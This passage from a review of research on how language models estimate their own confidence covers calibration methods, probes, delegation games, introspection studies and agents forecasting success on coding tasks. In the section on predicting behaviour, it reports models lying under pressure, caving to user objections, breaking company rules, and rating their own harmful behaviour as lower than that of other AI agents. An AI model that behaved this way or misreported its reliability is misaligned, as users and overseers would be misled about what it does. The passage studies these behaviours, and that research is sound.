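The same model can score well or badly on confidence depending on the questions and the format. In *The Metacognitive Probe* (Oliveira, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best score of eight models, 88 out of 100, on a task that asked for confidence from 1 to 10, but the worst, 41, on a second task that used a scale of 0 to 100. On the second task, it reported 100 on eleven of twelve questions and 95 on the other, and the grading program marked eight of its answers right. Much of the 47-point gap comes from the scoring, which deducts up to 30 points for confidence that barely varies. One of the four answers marked wrong was also a correct list of Nobel laureates, which the program rejected over a middle initial. Flat confidence is still a fault, because no threshold could have separated the wrong answers from the right ones.

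A model's confidence also depends on whose answer it is rating. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) presents the same answer either as the model's own or as the user's, and finds that models are overconfident in answers presented as their own.

Asking a model to rate something other than its confidence may be more informative than changing the rating scale. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models attempt 38 kinds of task and rate each attempt on confidence and six other qualities, including effort and ability. For most models, effort or ability distinguished failures from successes better than confidence did. The best rating beat confidence by an average of 7 to 10 percentage points of AUROC. That average overstates the gain, because the researchers picked the best rating after seeing the results and included confidence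 among the candidates, so the gain could never be negative.

### Token probabilities

Token probabilities can be read without asking the system another question. A multiple-choice answer needs only the probability of one letter, but a written answer usually has several tokens, and the confidence score depends heavily on how their probabilities are combined. The 0.74 for the sawmill date is an average. If the date takes six tokens and 0.74 is their geometric mean, the probability of the whole date is $0.74^6 \approx 0.16$. Multiplying tends to give long answers lower scores, and averaging can hide one very improbable token.

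Other possible wordings, such as "16 May 2011", lower both figures, and questions with several correct answers have a similar effect. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) found that the entropy of the first token, a measure of how widely its probability is spread, rose from 1.22 to 1.68 as the number of correct answers grew. A model that can give four suitable names therefore looks less sure than one that can give only one. P(True) was affected much less, because the model evaluates one proposed answer and the other names don't compete with it.

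Models that reason at length before answering have usually settled on an answer by the time they write it, so the answer token gets a probability near 1. Ackerman found that these models' token probabilities varied so little that they could hardly be correlated with the models' decisions.

Token probabilities can also improve a stated number. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) has the model begin its confidence with "0." and then reads the probability $P(d)$ of each digit that could come next:

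$$c = \sum_{d=0}^{9} P(d)\left(\frac{d}{10} + 0.05\right).$$

If the model gives 60% to the digit 9 and 40% to the digit 7, the result is 0.87. Someone reading only the text would usually see a 9 and not know about the 40% given to 7.

### Agreement across repeated samples

Here the researcher asks the same question $N$ times, with some randomness in how the model picks its tokens, and reports the share of answers that match the most common one. Suppose that ten runs of the sawmill question give May 16, 2011 seven times and three other dates once each. The confidence is 0.7. Semantic entropy, a related measure, first groups answers that mean the same thing and then uses the whole spread of groups:

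$$c = 1 - \frac{H}{\log_2 N},$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the groups in bits. For the ten imagined runs, $H$ is about 1.36 and $c$ is about 0.59. Either measure treats "16 May 2011" as a match if the program comparing the answers recognises it as the same date.

Measuring agreement doesn't require access to probabilities, but it does require running the model $N$ times. Its main weakness is that a model can repeat the same mistake and appear confident. If Grok 3 had learned a wrong date from a widely copied web page, it might give that date ten times out of ten. Conversely, a well-informed model looks unsure when its correct answers vary.

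*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared three methods on the same 50 graduate-level science questions, using GPT-4.1 mini. The rank correlation with correctness was 0.31 for agreement, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True), but stated confidence was the best guide to which answers to discard. All the differences were within the margin of error, so the sample was too small to rank the methods, but the results do show that none was reliable by itself. On 50 competition mathematics problems, the program could extract a stated confidence in only three cases.

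### A probe on internal activations

Between reading a token and producing the next one, a model computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on them, using questions where the outcome is already known. A simple one computes

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}},$$

where $h$ is the list of activations at a chosen point, such as the last token of the question, and training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. The output is a probability of success, which the researcher can obtain before the model has written anything.

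Building a probe requires access to the model's internals, which outside users of most commercial models lack, and a set of answers labeled correct or incorrect. The probe may fail on questions unlike those it was trained on, much as P(IK) lost calibration on new tasks. It might also have learned that the model usually gets questions about video game patches wrong, which is little help in judging its answer about a particular patch. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about whether the model's answer is correct, but not that the model uses this information. Researchers test for that by altering the activations and observing what the model does.

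### Choices with payoffs

Monkeys cannot report their confidence as a percentage, so some psychologists let the animals skip trials and check whether they skip the ones they would have failed. The same method works for language models, with the advantage that a model cannot succeed just by imitating how people talk about being sure.

A system's choice to answer or skip a question shows only a range for its confidence. In one test from the benchmark MIRROR, a right answer earns 3 points, a wrong one loses 1 and skipping earns 1. If a model has probability $p$ of being right, its expected score from answering is $3p - (1-p)$, which is more than 1 only if $p$ is above 0.5. If the model is maximizing its points, answering therefore shows that its confidence is above 50%, but not whether it is 55% or 99%.

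Bets may be less informative than they look. In another MIRROR test, a model stakes $w$ points, from 1 to 10, and wins or loses that amount. If its probability of winning is $p$, the expected gain is $w(2p-1)$, so the best stake is 10 when $p$ is above 0.5 and 1 when it is below. A stake of 6 may still reflect middling confidence, but the payoffs give the model no reason to report it that way.

### The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery

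In Cacioli's battery, a model answers each question, then chooses whether to keep or withdraw the answer and whether to bet that it is right. The battery has 524 questions in six domains: learning, metacognitive calibration, social cognition, attention, executive function and deciding whether to seek help. One executive-function question is whether 0.000999 or 0.00100 is larger. Twenty models each took the battery once, for a total of 10,480 evaluations. The main measure, the withdraw delta, is the score Δ defined earlier, averaged over the first five domains.

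| Model | Rank by accuracy | Withdraw delta (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9 | 39.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 31.6 |
| Qwen Coder 480B | 10 | 31.2 |
| Qwen 80B Instruct | 12 | 29.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 27.9 |
| Qwen 235B | 11 | 23.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 14 | 23.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 17 | 21.0 |
| GLM-5 | 1 | 14.6 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 18 | 5.1 |
| Qwen 80B Think | 4 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | −1.0 |

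Accuracy and withdraw delta are almost uncorrelated over the full set (0.16), although the selected rows give the impression of what Cacioli calls an inverted leaderboard, in which the less accurate models monitor better. Model size had no consistent effect either. On the calibration questions, the delta fell with size among the Qwen models, rose among the GPT-5.4 models and stayed flat among the Gemma models.

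Some of the figures depend on very few mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a delta of 93 points on executive function, where it got 86 of 88 questions right. Withdrawing both wrong answers and six of the right ones produces that delta. If the five domains count equally, those two wrong answers contribute nearly half of the model's leading average.

The clearest failure came from six learning questions designed to mislead. Seventeen of the 20 models got all six wrong, and they kept and bet on every one of those answers.

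### Ackerman's two games

In the Delegate Game, a model first answers a set of questions alone. It then receives a record of 50 other questions, marked to show how often a teammate was right. For each new question, the model chooses whether to answer or delegate, with the aim of maximizing the team's correct answers. A model that can predict which questions it would get wrong should delegate those.

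Ackerman tested 17 models or model settings, all from 2024 and 2025, on science and factual questions. He checked whether the models tended to answer the questions they had earlier got right on their own. He controlled for visible signs of difficulty such as topic, question length and, where possible, the model's own guess at how many college-educated people would know the answer. Many models showed a significant relation, but the partial correlation never exceeded 0.3. The maximum rose to nearly 0.5 when he used the spread of the model's earlier token probabilities instead of whether its earlier answer was correct. Newer models generally did better.

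Few of the models could use this to gain points. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet led its team to a higher score than the better player would have reached alone, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another. Some models hardly ever delegated, even to a teammate with a perfect record. The models also changed nearly 30% of their answers between the solo test and the game, so they may not have been acting on the confidence they had earlier.

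The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model sees a question from the solo test again, is told that its earlier answer was wrong, and has to choose a different one without seeing what it had answered. Since models sometimes change answers for no good reason, Ackerman ran a control in which the model was told that its earlier response had been "lost in transmission". A model that changes 25% of its answers in the control and 55% in the game scores 0.4, because the rate rose by 30 of a possible 75 percentage points.

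Many models scored above zero, but the best changed their answers only about half as much as they should have. A model could also raise its score without anticipating anything, by guessing, choosing implausible options or answering more erratically. Ackerman could rule out all three explanations on both multiple-choice sets only for GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. These three models were not the best at delegating, which suggests that judging whether one knows an answer and anticipating that answer are separate skills.

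### MIRROR

MIRROR, by Wang, is the largest of these tests, with 16 models and about 250,000 evaluations. It presents the same question in five ways, each in a fresh conversation. Depending on the version, the model can bet, skip, choose between a hard and an easy question, use tools, or just answer while a program counts its hedging words. If one sense of confidence guided all five behaviours, all five would indicate that the same questions were hard. Among the eight models with enough data, the average correlation between the behaviours ranged from −0.06 to 0.36.

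The method used to elicit confidence can change a model's answers. In a check on three models, average accuracy was 57% on plain questions, 61% when the prompt also requested a confidence rating, and 71% when it requested a bet. Wang treats the accuracy gap between betting and plain answering as a sign of overconfidence, but neither figure measures the models' stated confidence.

Models overestimated their success on tasks that combined two skills, such as spatial and temporal reasoning. Wang asked them to state their confidence as a percentage before each of 112 such tasks. Every model's average confidence was above 73%, but every model succeeded less than 54% of the time. This gap of at least 19 points is better evidence than Wang's index of the extra error that combining skills adds, which ranged from 0.43 to 0.76. The index is harder to interpret because, if each task counts only as a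 success or a failure, even a reasonable forecast of 50% is off by 0.5 every time.

Giving models only their past scores did not change how often they failed unassisted in their weaker subjects, but adding an instruction to act on the scores lowered that rate from about 60% to 51%. So the models could use the scores to some extent when told to. For the outside program that blocked attempts, overall success is a fairer test than the failure rate. Overall success rose from 37% to 47% when whoever took over the blocked work was right half the time.

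### Monitoring or caution

A model that withdraws an answer may have detected a mistake, or it may just withdraw a lot of answers. The withdraw delta partly separates these cases by subtracting the share of right answers withdrawn from the share of wrong answers withdrawn, so a model that withdraws everything scores zero. But the delta still depends on how cautious a model is. Two models could be equally good at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, each with an AUROC of 0.76. If one withdraws 69% of its wrong answers and 31% of its right ones, its delta is 38 points. If the other withdraws only 15% and 2%, its delta is 13, and it misses the 15-point mark that Cacioli uses for selective sensitivity. The battery's questions attach no reward or penalty to keeping or withdrawing an answer, so each model has to set its own threshold for how sure it must be to keep one.

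Cacioli accepts that the choice may measure response style as much as monitoring, and plans to add graded confidence ratings. He also argues that a separate study of token probabilities found the same inverted ranking, but that support weakened once he corrected the study's marking errors.

A model's general level of caution cannot explain the correlations Ackerman found, because a model that always delegates, or never does, will show no relation between its choices and its earlier uncertainty. A strong tendency either way can hide such a relation, and he suggests that this happened with GPT-5, which was very reluctant to delegate. It is harder to rule out that a model delegates questions that would look difficult to any reader. Ackerman found that visible cues of difficulty often predicted delegation as well as the model's own uncertainty did. He removed the cues he could measure and concedes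 that others may remain. The game still seems better than asking a model how confident it is, since stated confidence followed the visible cues more closely, and the token probabilities less closely, than the choices did.

Wang concludes instead that the weak point is control, and that better self-knowledge would not fix it. The gain from a simple instruction is consistent with that view, but the models could also have just become more cautious overall.

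*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) separates these possibilities by measuring confidence before offering any way out. The model first has to choose among four answers, which gives a confidence $C$ for each question. It then sees the same questions with an option to abstain. A standard way to describe its behaviour is

$$P(\text{answer}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(C-T)/\tau}},$$

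where $T$ is the confidence at which the model is equally likely to answer or abstain, and $\tau$ is how erratically it applies that threshold. A more cautious model has a higher $T$. A model whose abstentions have nothing to do with its confidence has a very large $\tau$, and how well $C$ itself separates right answers from wrong ones is then a question for AUROC.

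## What a system's confidence is based on

Grok 3 may have passed the sawmill question to its teammate because its memory of the date was weak, or because the question looked hard. Ackerman's controls could not fully separate these explanations. The distinction matters when models differ in what they know, because confidence based on how hard the question looks would be equally low in a model that had learned the date and one that had not.

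### The test of privileged access

A model has privileged access if it can use information about its own state that an outside observer can't get. The usual test compares the model's predictions of its own behaviour with those of a second model that has the same evidence about that behaviour. If the first model's predictions are better, it probably has information that the second one lacks.

*Looking Inward* (2024) introduced a test of whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than another model trained on examples of that behaviour. In one pairing, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 70B to predict its own responses to hypothetical prompts, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the same number and mix of examples of Llama's behaviour. Llama predicted itself better than GPT-4o did, and the other models tested also had an advantage when predicting themselves. *Would this change your answer?* (2026)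 applied the same kind of test to predicting how a change to the prompt would affect a model's answer. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B each learned to predict both themselves and the other model, but neither had an advantage when predicting itself.

Comparing a model's predictions about itself with an outsider's can mislead in both directions. The outsider may predict better because it is more capable in the subject. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B was better than Llama3-70B at predicting whether Llama's answers were correct, but Qwen could also answer more of the questions correctly and check Llama's answers against its own. The researchers therefore repeated the test with the answers hidden, and again concluded that the models had little special information about themselves. Conversely, a model may predict better than an outsider just by working out what it would answer.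 In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept this as privileged access but point out that it requires no separate process that monitors the model.

Evidence about a model's self-knowledge also depends on what the model is asked to predict. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), models judged the temperature (how randomly the software picks tokens) at which they had written a sentence, and other models judged the same sentence for comparison. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' inner workings, cites a finding that models predict their own temperature no better than other models'. But temperature is a setting of the surrounding software, so a failure to report it is weak evidence about whether a model can tell that it remembers a date.

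### What ten models learned about their own accuracy

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, examined what a model learns when researchers train it to judge itself. They used ten small open-weight models, which anyone can download, and five datasets of multiple-choice questions. Academic subjects and arithmetic (such as 48213 × 87) each had two datasets, one with four answer options and one with ten, and medicine had one.

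Because the models answered without written reasoning, Yax and colleagues could define a model's accuracy on a single question as the probability it gave to the right option. They also measured output consistency, which is how concentrated the model's probabilities are, whether or not they favor the right option. It is one minus the ratio of the entropy to its maximum. The confidence score based on semantic entropy has the same form, but it is calculated from repeated samples instead of the probabilities of the answer options. Output consistency ranges from 0, when the model spreads its probability evenly, to 1, when it puts all of it on one option.

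The researchers then added a small set of trainable weights to each model and a probe that read its final layer. They trained both to predict the model's accuracy on a question before it answered. They kept whole topics, such as philosophy and ophthalmology, out of the training data for testing. On these topics, the percentages the untrained models stated had a correlation of only 0.04 with their accuracy. After training, the correlation was 0.73. Part of the improvement may come from reading a probe instead of a stated number, but it appeared in every model and on every dataset.

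Confidence was trained to predict accuracy, but on academic and medical questions it followed consistency more closely. For Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions, confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. On arithmetic, it correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

Yax and colleagues attribute the reversal to how close the test questions were to the training questions. The arithmetic topic kept for testing was easy multiplication, and the models had trained on easy addition and on harder multiplication. Ophthalmology has no such close neighbours among the other medical topics. Three further results fit this explanation:

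- Models trained on arithmetic went back to following consistency when tested on academic and medical questions.
- Across all the test questions, the less a question resembled the 100 nearest training questions, the closer confidence came to consistency and the further it moved from accuracy (a correlation of 0.49).
- On academic and medical questions, consistency tracking appeared early in training. Accuracy tracking came later, and only on the questions used for training.

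### A question the model reliably gets wrong

The two signals differ most when a model is sure of a wrong answer. Suppose a model gives 97% to a wrong option on a four-option question and 1% to each of the others. Its accuracy is 0.01. The entropy is about 0.168 and the maximum for four options is 1.386, so consistency is 1 − 0.168/1.386 ≈ 0.88. On another question, the model gives 97% to the right option and 1% to each of the others. Its accuracy is now 0.97, but its consistency is still 0.88. If confidence depends only on consistency, it must be the same for both questions.

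Suppose also that the model's favourite option is right on 80% of the questions with this consistency. The confidence report that minimises expected squared error is then the average accuracy, 0.8 × 0.97 + 0.2 × 0.01 ≈ 0.78. That report is perfectly calibrated over the whole group, but it is about 0.77 too high on every question that the model reliably gets wrong. Its AUROC within the group is 0.5. More training on the same signal cannot raise the AUROC, because the signal does not distinguish the questions the model reliably gets right from those it reliably gets wrong.

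Yax and colleagues found much the same pattern. Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence was far too high on many medical questions where its accuracy was close to zero. Its confidence also never fell below 25%, the level of chance, although its accuracy often did. Confidence based on consistency would have the same floor. If the model's favourite option is right at least a quarter of the time at every level of consistency, and the model spreads the rest of its probability evenly over the other options, then its average accuracy is at least 25% at every level.

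Their explanation is that a model has access only to its own beliefs, and can hold a false belief as firmly as a true one. That may be why most models bet on their wrong answers to the misleading questions in Cacioli's battery. People may have a similar limit. Yax and colleagues cite an experiment by Caziot and Mamassian in which people's confidence in what they saw matched their self-consistency more closely than their accuracy. However, that study defined self-consistency as the probability of giving the same answer again.

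Yax and colleagues call consistency tracking a first-person form of metacognition, because the model reads a property of its own state. Accuracy tracking is more like third-person knowledge, which an observer might gain by watching the model succeed at some topics and fail at others. To check that the probe wasn't just copying the answer probabilities at the end of the network, they retrained all the models with the probe in the middle of the network. Consistency tracking remained, but most of the accuracy tracking disappeared, and the overall correlation with accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.55.

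Both labels go somewhat beyond the evidence. The study didn't test whether another model could predict the same consistency from the question alone, so the signal may be less private than "first-person" suggests. On arithmetic, confidence may have tracked accuracy because the added weights learned some arithmetic from the 108,000 training sums. To give low confidence to a sum that the original model reliably gets wrong, a network needs some information about the right answer that the original model failed to use.

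### Judgments of difficulty that models share

Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, looked for self-knowledge in what models say about themselves. They asked 20 models, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for yes-or-no judgments about questions from six benchmarks. One such judgment was whether the model could answer a factual question without the paragraph that normally comes with it.

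Moran and Whiting's factor analysis treats each yes or no as the result of a hidden score passing or missing a threshold, with a different threshold for each model. If a cautious model and a bold one use the same scale of difficulty, the bold one will almost always be the one that says yes when they disagree. The models came close to this pattern on factual questions. On SQuAD, a set of general knowledge questions, one shared factor accounted for about 55% of the variation in confidence. The method's assumptions failed on the harder mathematics and coding benchmarks, so they treat their mathematics and coding factor results as exploratory.

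Models could share a scale and still have some self-knowledge, so Moran and Whiting also compared them in pairs. They tested whether a model that says it can answer a question does better than one that says it can't, using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 0 when there is no relation and 1 when the relation is perfect. The average was 0.037 on SQuAD and 0.025 on one of the mathematics benchmarks. Even these small values may not reflect self-knowledge, because a stronger model will both say yes more often and be right more often. The relation vanished when they compared only models of similar accuracy.

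One mathematics benchmark seemed to be an exception, with a τ of 0.072 that did not depend on differences in accuracy. The effect came from pairs in which only one model was trained in step-by-step reasoning. When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models often solved it first and then reported the result. Moran and Whiting don't count this as self-knowledge, which they define as judging an ability without using it. A judgment based on an attempt may still be just as good or better for someone who only wants to know whether the answer will be right.

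The models' shared judgment of difficulty was a poor predictor of actual difficulty on the questions where it would be most useful. On SQuAD, its correlation with how hard the questions were for the models was 0.591, but this fell to 0.230 when questions on which nearly all the models performed alike or gave the same judgment were excluded.

Moran and Whiting also collected 20 judgments per question from one typical model on each benchmark, and compared the share of yes answers with the average judgment of all the models. On SQuAD, Claude 3 Haiku's own judgments predicted its success with an AUROC of 0.622, while the average of all the models predicted it with 0.750. However, averaging cancels individual models' errors, so the average could predict better even if each model had private information about itself.

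A model may also have weak private information that a single yes or no doesn't show. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, looked for such information in the activations of three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own activations or those of another model reading the same question. Over all the questions, probes using the model's own activations were generally no more accurate than probes using the other model's.

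Part of the reason is that the models tend to succeed and fail together. On factual questions, two models were both right or both wrong about 80% of the time, so a probe that detects whether model B knows the answer will usually be right about model A too. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked at the questions that only one of the two models got right. On these, a model's own activations gave better predictions than the other model's in all nine comparisons on factual questions, by about 5%, but gave no advantage in mathematics.

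Choosing questions where the two models differ probably enlarges the gap, because any sign that B knows the answer is then misleading about A. But this selection can't be the whole explanation, since it produced no gap in mathematics. The advantage also grew through the layers of the network, which is consistent with each model retrieving its own facts from memory. So models do seem to have some private information about factual answers, but it is weak and shows up mainly on the minority of questions where they differ.

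### Predicting behaviour instead of answers

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict their own behavior, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user objected, lie under pressure or break a company's rules. The researchers ran nine sets of tests on 12 models or model settings and correlated the predicted rates with the actual ones.

| Who predicted the model's behaviour | Information provided | Average correlation |
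|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Description of the situation | +0.04 |
| The model itself | Its measured behaviour in other situations | +0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, as an outside analyst | The same record of behaviour | +0.28 |
| The model itself | The exact test questions | +0.24 |
| The model, asked about AI agents in general | The exact test questions | +0.28 |
| Other models, asked about themselves | The exact test questions | +0.35 |

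The analyst outperformed the model itself by about 0.10 (confidence interval 0.02 to 0.19), perhaps because Claude Sonnet 4 is better than many of the tested models at reading a record. But the models did no better with their own records than with another model's, and when they saw the exact questions, their predictions fitted other models' behaviour nearly as well as their own (+0.25 against +0.27). Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the models' answers describe AI assistants in general.

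The self-specific part of the models' predictions was mostly a bias. On average, models predicted rates of harmful behaviour 0.15 lower for themselves than for a capable AI agent in general. They also predicted higher scores for themselves on knowledge questions, which fits the overconfidence that other studies find.

These results bear only indirectly on confidence in an answer. The closest task was predicting accuracy in different academic subjects. The models were so alike on it that only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to individual models, so self-knowledge could add almost nothing. Blandfort and Pawar also suggest why predicting a single response may differ from predicting a rate over many situations. A single response depends on one pass through the network, which might contain usable information about that response, but no single pass represents the rate.

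### Reports about internal activations

Neurofeedback experiments test more directly whether a model can report its internal state. In human neurofeedback, a person watches a live measure of their own brain activity and learns to change it. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, adapted this method for language models. They ran sentences about moral and immoral acts through a model, measured its activations along a chosen direction, and labelled each sentence 0 or 1 based on the result. They then gave the model a series of labelled sentences and had it label a new one.

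Accuracy rose with the number of examples. The models did best when the direction separated moral from immoral sentences, and they did better on directions along which activations varied a lot than on those with little variation. Their accuracy stayed well below what an ideal observer of the activations could achieve. Ji-An and colleagues conclude that models can report some of their activations, within a space much smaller than the full activation space.

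Singh and colleagues argue that the models may have learned to label the sentences without using the activations. For instance, a model can notice from the examples that 1 means "immoral". When Singh and colleagues used a direction based on randomly shuffled moral labels, accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the more common label. That result alone fits Ji-An and colleagues' view that models can't report many directions. But simple classifiers that saw only the input embeddings, the numbers that represent each token before the network processes it, predicted the labels for the directions with the most variation at least as well as the models did, which is harder to reconcile with that view. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) also objects that the original experiments didn't ensure privileged access.

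Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, chose an internal state that should be harder to guess from the text. They gave a model a false claim, such as that the capital of France is New York, and then asked for the capital. As the model reasoned, they copied its activations at many points into a separate run that turned them into text. They recorded how often "Paris" or "New York" came out, and called this share the dominance of each belief. After 30 labelled examples, the model had to predict whether a belief's dominance would be low, medium or high.

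Singh and colleagues repeated the prediction with classifiers given only the embeddings of two names from the prompt, such as "France" and "New York". Chance performance is 0.33.

| Model and belief | Model's own predictions | Classifier given two names |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, true answer | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Llama, false claim | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Gemma, true answer | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Gemma, false claim | 0.42 | 0.50 |

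The classifiers could train on up to 450 examples, compared with 30 for the models. The classifiers' success shows that the names alone contain enough information to do the task this well, but not that the models used that information.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also tested Llama and Gemma on 356 cases where the two models' dominance scores differed. Each model predicted its own scores better than the other's. A pattern in the text that was equally available to both models wouldn't produce this result. But the researchers chose cases where Gemma's scores were far from zero and Llama's were close to it. If Gemma tended to choose labels for strong dominance and Llama labels for weak dominance, each would predict its own scores better even without self-knowledge.

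The other evidence comes from changing the activations without changing the text. When the researchers injected the false belief into Gemma, the share of "high" predictions for that belief rose from 17% to 47%. Injecting an unrelated belief had little effect on either model. So the predictions depend on the model's internal state. Singh and colleagues reply that the injection may just disturb an ordinary calculation about the two names, and Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues accept that the result doesn't establish a separate monitoring process.

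Another test in the same study did not require the model to report anything. Llama more often followed an instruction about whom to trust in a conflict when both beliefs were strong. When told to trust the user, it accepted the false claim in 39% of cases with little internal conflict and 53% of cases with a lot. The researchers then artificially raised the conflict in cases where the model had originally given the true answer. The answer changed 10.3% of the time when the instruction favoured the user and 1.4% of the time when it favoured the model's own knowledge. Singh and colleagues don't address this result in their critique. It could still have a simple explanation. The instruction to trust the user may already have brought the model closer to changing its answer, so the same increase in conflict had more effect.

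*Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, compares the confidence that Llama-3.1-8B states with the uncertainty in its answer probabilities on a separate run. The two agreed better than chance even before any fine-tuning for the task. When the researchers trained the model only to answer or delegate, its stated confidence also improved, which suggests that delegating and stating confidence use the same internal signal. Altering the activations related to certainty changed the confidence reports while leaving the accuracy of the answers largely intact, which is good evidence that an internal signal affects the reports. It is less clear whether that signal is private to the model, because a question that looks hard could both make its answers more uncertain and lower its stated confidence.

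### How far the results conflict

Moran and Whiting measured something different from Ashuach and colleagues, so their findings on factual questions don't necessarily conflict. A model's activations can contain weak information about its own memory even if that information doesn't affect its yes-or-no judgments. The Llama-3.1-8B results support this reading, since training made the model's stated confidence follow its uncertainty more closely.

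Blandfort and Pawar's results are also compatible with *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), in which models learned to describe features of their own processing, such as which parts of the input affected their output. A model explained its own processing better than other models could, even when those models were more capable. Describing an effect inside one pass through the network is very different from estimating how often a model gives in to users across many conversations.

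The two sides of the dispute over Ji-An and colleagues' experiments explain the same results in incompatible ways. The input-only classifiers make Ji-An and colleagues' original conclusion hard to maintain. They also weaken the similar evidence from Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, but largely don't affect the conflict experiment or the comparison between models. They don't affect *Looking Inward*, which did compare models.

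Singh and colleagues raise a stricter and broader objection. They count a report as introspection only if it comes from a second-order process, one that represents something about the model's other representations, such as "my answer was a guess". A model uses its activations when it judges the sentiment of a sentence, but nobody would call that introspection.

They applied this standard to an experiment by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic, in which Claude models sometimes detected that a researcher had altered their activations. They couldn't test the same Claude model, so they used open-weight models and added trials that changed only the prompt, telling the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported these prompts as changes to their activations, and couldn't tell the two apart even when given a separate option for each. The models may have detected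 only that something was unusual.

None of the experiments here establishes a second-order process, and the definition that Burnell and colleagues use doesn't require one. Confidence can be useful even without privileged access. On SQuAD, GPT-4o's judgments predicted its own success with an AUROC of 0.731, while the average of all the models' judgments did slightly better, at 0.751. Cues that every model shares can help a user decide which questions to check, but not which of two equally skilled models to trust when only one answers correctly.

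## Predicting success before, during and after a task

Most of the evidence so far concerns single answers. An agent's confidence has to cover a whole attempt, including steps it hasn't taken yet.

### What the estimate should predict

Kaddour and colleagues extend P(IK), the probability that "I know", to P(IS), the probability that "I succeed":

$$P(\text{IS}) = P(\text{agent}_M \text{ succeeds on } t \mid \mathcal{I}).$$

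Here $M$ is the model, $t$ is the task and $\mathcal{I}$ is the information available at that moment. Hathidara uses the same target at every step, rather than the correctness of the latest step, because a long task usually has many routes to a solution. It is therefore often unclear whether a single step was correct, but the final outcome is clear.

The definition has a useful consequence. If every estimate equals the true probability given the information at hand, then the average estimate equals the success rate at every stage:

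$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[P(\text{success} \mid \mathcal{I})\bigr] = P(\text{success}).$$

Suppose an agent will complete 30 of 100 tasks. A calibrated forecaster that can't tell the tasks apart reports 30% for all of them. Halfway through, it might report 60% for 40 tasks and 10% for the other 60. At the end, if it can run a reliable test, it reports 100% for 30 tasks and 0% for 70. The estimates spread apart, but their average stays at 30%. If average confidence rises or falls during the work, the estimates must have been miscalibrated at some stage. AUROC should never fall as information accumulates, because an ideal forecaster could always ignore the new information.

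### Forecasts on short coding tasks

In their first experiment, Barkan and colleagues asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to forecast their success on 1,140 short Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark. Each model read a problem and, without solving it, estimated its chance of solving it in one attempt. It wrote the code in a separate conversation. In the forecast prompt, the researchers warned that failing after predicting success would be a very serious mistake. They switched off hidden reasoning because a reasoning model could otherwise solve the problem before forecasting the result.

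Despite the warning, every model overestimated its success rate, though most did better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they wouldn't. Among Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as general capability rose, and AUROC appeared to improve. The Llama and GPT families showed neither trend. The improvement in AUROC is more informative than the fall in overconfidence, because overconfidence falls whenever a model solves more tasks while making the same forecasts. Still, most Claude models had a lower AUROC than several of the Llama and GPT models.

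### Asking the agent as it works

In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues used 499 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, each of which requires an agent to fix a software issue by editing a code repository. They tested ten models or model settings, five from OpenAI and five from Anthropic. The agent could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command. After each call, it estimated its chance of fixing the issue with the calls it had left, and it gave a final estimate after submitting its work.

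All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the agent learned more about the task. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in this experiment, became substantially less overconfident. The reasoning models did no better than the others, and some did worse.

Discrimination changed differently in each model family. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they would complete and more slowly on tasks they would fail. Their AUROC therefore rose in the early steps, then fell below its starting level as confidence on the failed tasks caught up. For several Sonnet models, AUROC recovered when they reflected on their submitted work. AUROC rose during the work for all the OpenAI models except GPT-5.1 at medium reasoning effort. In four of the ten cases, all of them OpenAI models, the final AUROC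 was significantly higher than the AUROC after the first tool call.

Part of this difference may come from the scoring. When an agent finished early, the researchers carried its last estimate forward to the remaining steps. The length of an attempt can therefore affect AUROC, as in the earlier example of a 10-step success and a 30-step failure. If failures run longer, confidence that rises with every step will lower AUROC, and confidence that falls with every step will raise it.

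### Asking a separate copy of the model

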